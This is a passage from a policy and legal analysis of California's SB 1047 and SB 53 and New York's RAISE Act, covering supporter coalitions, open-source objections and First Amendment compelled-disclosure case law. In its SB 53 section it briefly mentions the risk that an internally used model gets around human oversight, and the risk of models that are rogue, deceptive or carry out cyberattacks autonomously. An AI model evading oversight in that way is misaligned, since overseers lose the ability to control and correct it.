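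Few others with a background in open development joined him. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action) released *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It noted praise from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the open-source blockchain Ethereum, and from Elon Musk, whose company xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model that March. But xAI competed with OpenAI and Meta, so Musk was hardly disinterested, and the release named no open-source foundation.

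### Who joined the three coalitions

California legislative staff list the organisations that register a position on a bill. The table compares the lists for SB 1047 in June 2024 and SB 53 in September 2025. It also includes the supporters that SB 1047's sponsors named when Newsom vetoed the bill. Some groups could fit in more than one row.

| Type of group | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, sponsors' list at the veto | SB 53, September 2025 |
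|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Redwood Research, The Future Society and others | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Secure AI Project, Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and others |
| Labour | SEIU California | SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, UFCW, the Iron Workers, California Federation of Labor Unions | SEIU California, the Iron Workers, California Federation of Labor Unions |
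| Consumers, parents and children | None | Parents Together | Common Sense Media, Parents Together Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction and others |
| Technology equity | None | None named | TechEquity Action |
| Privacy | None; Oakland Privacy would support if amended | None named | Oakland Privacy, Public Interest Privacy Center |
| Civil liberties | None; EFF would support if amended | None named | None |
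| Open source | None | None named | None |

The June 2024 list had 39 supporters, mostly AI safety groups and small companies or investors. SEIU California, a service workers' union, was the only labour organisation. By the end of September the sponsors had added more unions, the National Organization for Women and over 180 artists, most of them from Hollywood. Their release also counted "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition.

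Recruiting worked particularly well among AI researchers. The sponsors counted more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies as supporters. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, among those who signed a public statement. OpenAI opposed the bill, so any of its current employees who signed were opposing their employer. The employees' support was good evidence that safety testing was practical, but they had no special authority on whether a bill restricted speech.

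The SB 53 coalition was broader. Its register has 56 entries, three of which are names for Encode. The most noticeable additions were organisations concerned with children and parents. TechEquity Action also joined. It had not been a registered supporter of SB 1047, although Assembly staff had quoted TechEquity's principles in their analysis of that bill.

Privacy is the one neighbouring field where the sponsors clearly gained support. Oakland Privacy moved from "support if amended" on SB 1047 to support for SB 53. Recruiting alone probably didn't change its position, because SB 53 lacked SB 1047's rule requiring computing-cluster operators to keep customer records. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes human rights and democratic values in AI policy, also supported SB 53 and was probably the closest to a civil-liberties group among the listed supporters. EFF took neither side,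 and the American Civil Liberties Union and CDT are not listed either.

New York's legislature does not publish a comparable register, so the RAISE Act's supporters are harder to count. The Tech Oversight Project campaigned for the act, and Tech Oversight California registered in support of SB 53. This suggests that the coalitions overlapped somewhat, but it does not show that the New York sponsors were any better at recruiting civil-liberties groups.

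The unions and parents' groups were useful allies because legislators care about their members' votes. The sponsors reported that over 4,000 people called Newsom's office in September 2024 to ask him to sign SB 1047. But a union cannot reassure a legislator about prior restraint, and some of the new allies may have made free-speech advocates more suspicious. For example, the Parents Television and Media Council, which supported SB 53, has long campaigned for stricter enforcement of television indecency rules.

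### Whether a seat limits the state's power

An open-source developer could reasonably have regarded the board seat as a poor substitute for legal protection. The governor would choose the member, and the other eight could outvote that person. The main legal risks in releasing weights were lawsuits by the attorney general and how a court would judge reasonable care, and the board controlled neither. Having an open-source developer on the board also would not have changed whether the bar on risky releases was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

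Wiener's side had a reasonable answer on the compute thresholds. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the board would have worked with the Government Operations Agency to adopt the regulations defining which models the bill covered. The board's open-source member would have taken part in the decisions that worried Mozilla and its allies, instead of just commenting on them. The June text also required new thresholds to reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted standards.

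That text also partly met the request from Mozilla and its allies for regular updates. It called for annual updates with input from open-source developers, but did not mention civil society, which the group had also wanted the regulator to consult. It did not commit the regulator to loosening the rules as models proved safe, and it let the regulator move the compute thresholds in either direction.

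The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, after considering input from the open-source community among others. The September version removed that power. It requires the Department of Technology to consult open-source developers, but the department can only recommend changes, and only the legislature can make them. Open-source developers lost their reserved seat, but no agency can extend the law to them by regulation.

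## SB 53: replacing limits on release with duties to publish

Scott Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, left out every part of SB 1047 that limited what a developer could release. The first version kept only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and in July Wiener added duties to publish safety information. These changes met most of the free-speech and open-source objections to SB 1047. They also made compelled speech the main constitutional question, because the bill now mostly required publishing.

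### EFF's proposal and the first version of SB 53

The first version of SB 53 closely resembled what EFF had wanted in March 2024, when it urged Senator Scott Wiener to refocus SB 1047 on CalCompute. The legislative record does not show that he was following its advice. In their September analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) named SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the working group's report as inspirations for the bill, and did not mention EFF. In the July announcement, Wiener described CalCompute as industrial strategy and linked it to his earlier work on semiconductor manufacturing and net neutrality.

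A simpler explanation is that CalCompute and whistleblower protection were already in SB 1047 and were the parts critics had objected to least. SB 53 also didn't provide the full state funding EFF had asked for. EFF's letter may have helped show Wiener that CalCompute was safe to keep, but there is no direct evidence even of that.

### What the new bill left out

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's bar on risky releases. A large frontier developer (one above both the compute and revenue thresholds) must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It may then release the model regardless of what the assessments found. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

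SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's liability for harm, which would have let the attorney general sue a developer for taking too little care. A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement about risk, or fails to follow its own published framework. Victims of a disaster would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

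The shutdown duty shrank in two steps. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed that a framework disclose whether the company could promptly shut down models it owned and controlled. The bill did not require anyone to have that ability. By September, the bill no longer listed shutdown among the topics a framework must cover.

These changes remove the prior-restraint objection almost entirely. A developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so it can post the weights and the report at the same time, and no official has to approve either one. The closest thing to a limit on release is the duty to follow one's own framework. If a company promised not to release the weights of any model that passes a certain biology test and then released them, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But the company chose to make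 that promise, and it can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a source from suing newspapers that had printed his name after promising to keep it secret. The comparison with SB 53 is imperfect because the newspapers volunteered their promise, while the law requires a company to have some kind of framework. Still, the state does not tell the company what to promise about releasing weights.

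SB 53 also removes most of the open-source objection, because it drops SB 1047's rules on who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. The July text, as amended in committee, counted the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so a large company that slightly modified a downloaded frontier model might have qualified as its developer. Under the September text, developer status depends on how much computing power the person has used. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model with little computing power therefore has no duties under the law, and the original developer is not liable under it for the result.

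A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish much less than a large one. Its report needs only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Most open developers already publish these in a model card, the document that normally accompanies a release, and the law accepts a model card as the report.

In September the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still asked for a statement that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. They were mainly concerned about incident reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of its frontier models, and the bill leaves unclear whether a copy fine-tuned by someone else still counts as the developer's model. Their objection to the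 drafting was fair, but the practical burden is small. The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so the developer does not have to monitor what others do. The September text also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, so that unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

### Trust but verify

Wiener presented the July amendments as applying the working group's phrase "trust, but verify". Trust here means letting companies write their own rules. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, whether outsiders test its models, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets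 around human oversight.

The working group justified such disclosure by comparing AI with tobacco, whose makers hid what they knew about lung cancer. AI companies likewise know more about their models than anyone else does. Wiener added that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols, so the bill would mainly hold everyone to the same rules. Anthropic supported the bill for a similar reason, warning that without it companies might cut back on disclosure to compete. The voluntary commitments are a good answer to complaints about cost but a weaker one to a constitutional challenge, because a company's choice to publish something does not give the state the power to require it.

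In July the committee's staff argued that companies should not assess themselves without independent oversight, just as students should not grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to require annual outside audits from 2030, but removed the requirement in September. To verify companies' statements, the state then had to rely on incident reports, a ban on materially false statements, and whatever employees were willing to tell it.

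### Employees who report dangers

SB 53 most plainly protects speech through its whistleblower rules. A developer may not prevent a covered employee from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against one who does. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act.

To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who turns out to be mistaken can therefore still be protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

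Trade groups argued that existing law was enough because it already protected workers who reported illegal acts or unsafe working conditions. The working group had explained that this might not be enough, because a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may be doing something dangerous without breaking any law. SB 53 partly closes that gap by making it a violation for a large developer to ignore its framework, and by protecting workers who report danger even when no law has been broken.

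The July version protected all employees and outside organisations that helped a company assess or manage catastrophic risk. The September version covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who learned of a violation could probably use the general whistleblower law, but would have less protection when reporting a danger that broke no rule. As staff pointed out, outside testers and auditors lost their protection under the bill.

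### Three cases on compelled disclosure

A law that makes a company publish something about its products regulates the company's speech, and whether it survives in court depends on how strictly a judge reviews it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels of review. Courts by default apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate the content of speech, and few laws survive it. They apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, such as advertising, and an even more lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), to some compelled commercial disclosures.

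Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. They could still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let the state require lawyers to say so. Under *Zauderer*, a state may compel a commercial disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most laws they review under this test.

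*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that test harder to use. California required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which try to persuade women not to have abortions, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to the notice, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Since then, companies have been able to argue that even an accurate disclosure fails the test if its subject is controversial.

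The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Elon Musk's social media company had challenged a law that made platforms report to the state on how they handled hate speech, racism, misinformation and similar content. The court decided that these reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. But it suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its terms of service and its existing moderation policies.

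### A framework that the company writes itself

SB 53 holds up well under *NIFLA*, a case about clinics that had to post a message written by the state about a service they opposed. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own words and may conclude that its models pose hardly any risk.

*X Corp.* helps both sides. The court seemed willing to let the state require companies to disclose existing practices, such as how they protect their weights or whether outsiders tested a model. But the state also chose the topics, as it did for the social media platforms, and some of them call for judgment. To say whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk", a company has to make a prediction using the state's definition of a catastrophe.

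Another Ninth Circuit decision from 2024, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, is closer to this part of SB 53. It concerned a law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. The court applied strict scrutiny, reasoning that the law made businesses "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content. California could reply that, unlike those reports, a report on whether a model can help build a weapon mostly doesn't make a company judge other people's speech.

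The state may have more trouble with the word "uncontroversial". Appeals judges have blocked cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A company challenging SB 53 would surely quote Assembly staff, who wrote in both of their 2025 analyses that the extent of the risk from rogue or deceptive AI is "the subject of considerable disagreement among experts".

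Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, and to tie disclosures to information that helps people evaluate a product. The short report that SB 53 requires from every frontier developer fits that advice, but the risk summaries that large developers must add fit it only partly.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first test of a California AI disclosure law concerns AB 2013, not SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it included copyrighted or personal material. Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, destroyed the value of its trade secrets and was unconstitutionally vague. Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply,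 according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He found that the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries could help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The company had claimed that the law's real aim was to root out bias in training data. Bernal answered that this came from a supporter's testimony and appeared nowhere in the statute.

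The ruling helped California less than the result suggests. Bernal was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to apply *Zauderer* because the case was so far from misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny, left open whether the law demanded more than it needed to, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. If even a list of data sources gets intermediate scrutiny, a forecast of catastrophic risk is unlikely to get a more lenient standard.

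xAI appealed. On 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal, and ten days later the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The company wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling on that ground could reach SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, though people on California's side of the case thought that an unlikely outcome. Its account of the litigation, from July, describes no separate free-speech suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and neither does Sokhansanj and Arnold's from June.

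California has had help that Wiener lacked in 2024. In July, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates for free speech, filed a brief defending AB 2013. The institute argued that transparency laws can break up companies' "information monopolies" and help people make informed decisions (Knight First Amendment Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center joined a separate brief on the same side. Neither group was writing about SB 53, but both rejected the idea that free-speech principles always support a company that wants to disclose less.

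### The climate-disclosure ruling

A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosure may matter more for SB 53 than the decision about training data. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided panel ruled on two California laws. Wiener wrote SB 253, which requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). SB 261 requires large companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change.

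WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the panel sorted the duties by subject. Emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys are facts about the company that matter to investors, so reporting them is commercial speech, and the duty to do so probably survives intermediate scrutiny. Emissions from suppliers and customers are too remote from the company's operations, so the duty to report them gets strict scrutiny and probably fails. The judges thought all of SB 261 was probably unconstitutional because it made companies answer a "speculative and contested policy question".

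No court has applied this reasoning to frontier AI, but some of SB 53 fits it easily, because a company's security practices, its use of outside testers and its compliance with its own framework are facts about its own operations. An estimate of whether its model might help someone kill more than 50 people looks more like the climate-risk report. An open-weight developer has a further argument, because much of its risk depends on what other people do with the weights, just as the third kind of emissions depends on other companies.

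California would have some good replies. SB 261 required companies to report how climate change might affect their finances, while SB 53 requires a developer to report the dangers of a product that it built and tested. The panel compared emissions figures to product warnings, and a report on a model's dangerous capabilities is more obviously a product warning. But California would have weaker evidence that disclosure reduces harm. The judges credited studies showing that mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, and the state would struggle to produce a similar figure for catastrophes that have not happened.

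The ruling is also provisional. It decides only what the state may enforce while the case continues, and either side could ask a larger panel of the court to rehear it.

### The amendments of September 2025

Wiener made his last large set of changes on 5 September 2025, more than a year before the climate ruling. Several of them happened to remove the parts of the bill that the ruling would have put most at risk. The July column includes the amendments he accepted at the committee's hearing that month, and the last column gives the main concern each change answered.

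| Subject | July 2025 | September 2025 | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about risk | Banned if materially false or misleading | Allowed if made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances | Speech |
| Information a model gives out | No exemption | Does not count if a similar version is public elsewhere | Speech |
| Cyberattacks | Counts a model that assists in one | Counts a model that carries one out without meaningful human oversight | Speech and vagueness |
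| Decision to release a model | The company publishes its reasoning | No such duty | Speech and secrecy |
| Risk assessments of internal use | The company publishes them | The company sends the state a confidential summary | Secrecy |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Cost |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Cost |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | Probably secrecy |

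The good-faith exception did the most to protect speech. Without it, a company could have faced a penalty for honestly but wrongly judging a risk to be low, which was close to EFF's complaint about SB 1047's perjury clause. Companies would then have had good reason to publish as little as possible. The exception does not protect careless statements, because a statement must also have been reasonable.

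The change on cyberattacks brought the bill closer to regulating conduct. The July definition, like the one in SB 1047, included models that only helped a human attacker. The September definition includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out itself. It still includes expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which may consist entirely of information. But SB 53 uses the definition only to decide which risks a company must report on, so it does not prohibit a model from answering any question.

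SB 53's exemption for public information is also broader than SB 1047's, because it doesn't require that an ordinary person could have found the information. A model that repeats a published paper would be exempt even if only an expert could have found the paper. A model that combines several papers into new instructions probably would not be exempt, because nothing similar to those instructions exists elsewhere.

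Wiener probably did not make these changes to satisfy free-speech critics. None of the opposition letters the committee quoted in July or September made a First Amendment argument. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had objected to the phrase about assisting in a cyberattack because it seemed to cover ordinary software. Chamber of Progress had called SB 1047 a prior restraint, but it objected to SB 53's "forced transparency" because it worried that reports would reveal business strategy and security weaknesses. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the July text did not contain.

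The lower penalty was a concession on cost, but the trade groups still called $1 million excessive for a "possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct violations. The July version had given companies 30 days to correct the least serious violations, but that provision was apparently dropped along with the higher penalties.

Confidential summaries answered a complaint about secrecy and also weakened the speech objection, since a company that files a document with a regulator is not addressing the public. Large developers send these summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The trade groups still feared leaks. They also disliked that companies had to describe and justify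 whatever they removed from their published documents, and would have preferred a law that required no confidential information.

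## The RAISE Act: the same objections in New York

Alex Bores drafted the RAISE Act while SB 1047 was failing in California, so he could make concessions before critics had a bill to attack. In *The RAISE Act*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode recorded about a month before the 2025 session ended, he said he had accepted probably 95 percent of the public criticisms of the previous year's legislation. He also sent early drafts to five or six large AI companies and asked which provisions they could not accept. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he complained that some Californian venture capital firms had declined to comment on the drafts and later paid to fight the bill.

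### What Bores left out from the start

The draft that reporters saw in January 2025 had no shutdown requirement, Board of Frontier Models or public computing cluster, according to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. The text introduced in March also lacked SB 1047's perjury clause and its rules on computing-cluster customers. Bores had therefore dropped the provisions EFF had criticized over criminal penalties, privacy and shutdowns, but also the public cluster, the part of SB 1047 that EFF liked.

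Bores also left instructions for cyberattacks out of his bill. SB 1047 had counted some of these as a route to critical harm, and Dean Ball had cited them to argue that a developer could hardly avoid breaking the law. Bores said on the podcast that the cyber risk was already present and "maybe that ship has sailed". The New York bill could still have covered a model that committed a serious computer crime by itself. But Bores did not copy SB 1047's exemption for information that people could find elsewhere, so on that point his bill gave free-speech critics more to object to.

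From the beginning, the bill gave universities an exemption for academic research. If a university sold a frontier model outright, the buyer would take on the duties. The main duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, which left out small developers. The March text made one exception, requiring a company that planned to cross that threshold to publish a safety protocol before it began training. This requirement resembled the duty behind the "catch-22" complaint in California, and the bill no longer included it by June.

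In Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*, Bores said of SB 1047's critics, "I'm hoping to win over many of those." In an early response, Hugging Face told reporters in January that regulation should focus on specific applications rather than broad categories of model. No change to the shutdown rule could meet that objection.

### Three versions of the act

The New York State Senate published the RAISE Act as introduced in March 2025 and the version that both houses passed in June. The final text repeals and replaces the June version.

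| Subject | March 2025 | June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | The same | No bar |
| Harm done by another person | Counts if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Counts only if it was foreseeable as a probable result and reasonably preventable | No separate rule |
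| Small models trained on a frontier model's output | Count as frontier models at any cost | Count if they cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Contracts that waive liability under the act | Void | No rule | No rule |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | No rule | No rule |
| Information available elsewhere | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt |
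| Highest fine | 15 percent of the cost of computing power | $30 million | $3 million |

Two of the changes legislators had made by June directly helped developers of open models. Under the March wording, the developer of almost any capable open-weight model might have been held responsible for a stranger's crime, because the model could have made it easier. The June wording required the state to show much more. Legislators also removed the clause on liability waivers, which resembled the one Ball had criticised in SB 1047.

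On the podcast, Bores had called audits and whistleblower protection core parts of the bill, but the version that passed included neither. His office believed state labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*.

The final law narrows the university exemption to institutions in New York State but extends it to Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must still publish a short report with each model and report safety incidents, but civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to larger companies.

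### The bar on dangerous releases

The clause closest to a limit on publication barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It passed in June exactly as Bores had introduced it. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

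No official had to approve a release in advance, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine. If weights are speech, an order not to publish them would be a prior restraint. The case for the clause therefore depended on the same arguments about function and expression that Salib and his colleagues had made for SB 1047.

Bores defended the clause by comparing AI developers with tobacco and oil companies that knew their products were harmful and sold them anyway. He said developers would largely grade their own tests and would have to act only when those tests showed a danger. But the clause did not mention the developer's own findings, so the attorney general could have sued over a risk the company had missed or judged acceptable. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary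 discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. That overstates the power, because a court would have made the final decision, but developers would have had little guidance when deciding whether to release a model.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, showed how hard the standard could be to apply. A 1-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, yet nobody can measure a model's risk that precisely. The bill specified how large a harm had to be, but not how likely. Bores said of what counted as unreasonable that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, and he admitted that this answer was unsatisfying.

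Labenz also suggested a compromise in which the state would require a safety plan but be less strict in enforcing what happened afterwards. Bores replied that the bill was already the compromise.

### Bores on open source

Bores called the bill "agnostic" about whether a developer released its weights. He found it odd that companies asked for rules based on risk and then wanted regulators to ignore the risk of open release. Labenz, who was sympathetic to the bill, pointed out that a neutral rule is still harder on open developers. He expected Meta might have to hold back a future Llama model.

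Bores did not deny the open-source objection. He asked whether people believed that any capability should be kept from the public, citing detailed help with bioweapons as an example. Anyone who answered yes had accepted that some models should not be open, and the remaining argument was over which ones. His reply was more candid than Wiener's claim that SB 1047 did nothing to stifle open source. Bores also said that he did not want to shut down open development, and that legislators could change the law if it began to do so.

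His reply answered the free-speech objection less well. He cited the classification of government secrets as a limit that most people accept, but classification mainly binds people the government has trusted with those secrets. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Bores's other comparison, to restrictions on weapons, fits AI models better if courts treat them as tools.

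He also said he did not expect the bill to change companies' behaviour, since no board wants its product to kill 100 people. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* quotes him as writing that the act would require few changes from most AI companies and would remove the incentive to cut corners. Both statements fit a rule meant for the rare company that ignores its own safety plan, but they offered little reassurance to an open developer worried about the next generation of models.

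Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, mostly argued by analogy. When the bill passed the Senate, he asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts (Gounardes 2025, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). In December he compared the bill to "putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini". By comparing models to cars, he treated them as products, which is how the state would have wanted a court to see them, but he did not mention open source or speech in either statement.

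### The AI Alliance's letter

The AI Alliance (2025) made the most complete open-source objection in a letter to the leaders of both houses two days before the final votes. It predicted that the bill would amount to a "de facto ban", because developers would stop releasing large open models to New Yorkers. The June text of the bill addresses some of the letter's claims better than others.

The letter said developers would have to assess an "indefinite range of downstream uses". The bill confined critical harm to the weapons and autonomous crimes listed above, so a developer did not have to consider fraud, defamation or ordinary hacking by people. But it had to describe how it tested whether others could misuse or modify the model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm, which required some limited forecasting.

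The AI Alliance also objected that the limits on responsibility rested on "untested concepts", such as whether a developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented misuse. Courts have applied foreseeability in negligence cases for well over a century, so the concept is hardly untested, though no court had applied it to model weights. The wording favoured developers, too. When somebody else caused the harm, the state had to show three things:

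- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and one of a million downloaders uses them to make a weapon. The company could argue that such an attack was possible but never probable. The state would answer that, with so many downloaders, at least one attempt was likely. The third condition is riskier for an open developer because the state could argue that keeping the weights private was a reasonable security measure, and the bill did not settle whether it counted as one.

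The letter was mostly wrong to say that the bill would make open developers "liable for scenarios they cannot prevent". The bill gave victims no new right to sue and developers no new duty to pay for damage. The attorney general could seek to fine a developer for breaking the act's rules, and the developer could argue that someone else was responsible. Existing negligence law would still have applied.

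The letter said that guarding an open model against misappropriation was infeasible. The bill required cybersecurity protections only for models "within the large developer's control", which excludes downloaded copies. Malicious use of a model's weights could count as a safety incident, but the developer did not have to monitor other people's computers for it. The 72-hour reporting deadline began only when the developer learned of the incident or had good reason to believe it had happened.

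The AI Alliance predicted that providers of free models would forbid New York companies to use them. Such a licence term might not have kept the providers outside the act, which applied to any model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. An open developer cannot stop New Yorkers from downloading a file. A cautious company might still have added the term, or withheld the weights from everyone.

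The letter also warned that start-ups building on frontier models would face duties. Under the bill, a company that trained a smaller model on a frontier model's output could have produced a frontier model of its own, but it would have had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million on such models. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill, answered similar warnings about 9,000 start-ups by pointing out that none of them would have had to do anything. The AI Alliance had a stronger argument that start-ups would suffer if large developers stopped releasing weights.

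Bores believed that no existing model reached the bill's threshold. If he was right, the supposed ban would not have applied to any model in 2025. The bill might well have kept developers from releasing the weights of a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon and whose safeguards anyone could remove, and preventing such releases was part of its purpose.

### How the clause disappeared

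A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can negotiate changes with its sponsors and sign it on condition that the legislature passes those changes the following year. On the podcast, Bores had presented this as an advantage because people with doubts about a clause could still seek changes after June.

On 9 December 2025, Governor Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out every line of the RAISE Act and substituted language taken almost entirely from SB 53, which does not bar risky releases. Dayen, writing in The American Prospect, first reported the draft and noted that it omitted the RAISE Act's ban on such releases. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the sponsors secured several provisions in negotiations, including the 72-hour deadline and a new office to oversee developers, but did not recover the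 ban. Under the final text, a large developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it may deploy the model regardless of the results.

Supporters of the rewrite publicly argued for uniformity. Julie Samuels, head of the industry group Tech:NYC, said in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) that matching California would create a national standard. This was awkward for Bores, who had said in the spring that one standard was far better than several and that the uniformity objection would carry more weight once a state had passed a law, which California had since done.

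Hochul may have gone further than the industry asked. Sources told Issie Lapowsky, who reported on the draft for Transformer, that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. One source guessed that the political committee campaigning against Bores had frightened Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. Gounardes blamed "Big Tech and VC bullies", according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*.

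None of these accounts attributes the removal to an argument about free speech or open source. Hochul removed the clause along with the rest of the bill, under industry pressure to match California. The older objections may still have mattered indirectly, because California's SB 53 had no such clause to copy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed state bills' shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

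Open-source concerns had a small effect on the agreement. According to Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of its knowledge. The reporting section of the final law does not contain that sentence, but a developer could presumably explain what it did not know anyway, so the omission makes little difference.

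### Filing before release

The final law has one condition on release that SB 53 lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the new office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its major owners and its contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

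This is a much weaker restraint than the clause Hochul removed, because the office cannot reject a filing because it considers a model dangerous. Registration can still raise a First Amendment problem. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court overturned the punishment of a union leader who gave a recruiting speech in Texas without first registering as an organiser. New York would reply that it is registering large companies that sell a product, and that the form does not concern what their models express.

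The office can also write rules, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the act requires. In California, only the legislature can add such requirements. A company worried about compelled speech therefore has more reason to watch the regulators in New York, although the two states' current duties are nearly the same.

### Speech groups in New York

The most specific First Amendment warning about the act came from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which suggested that the federal government might challenge the disclosure rules as compelled speech under President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws.

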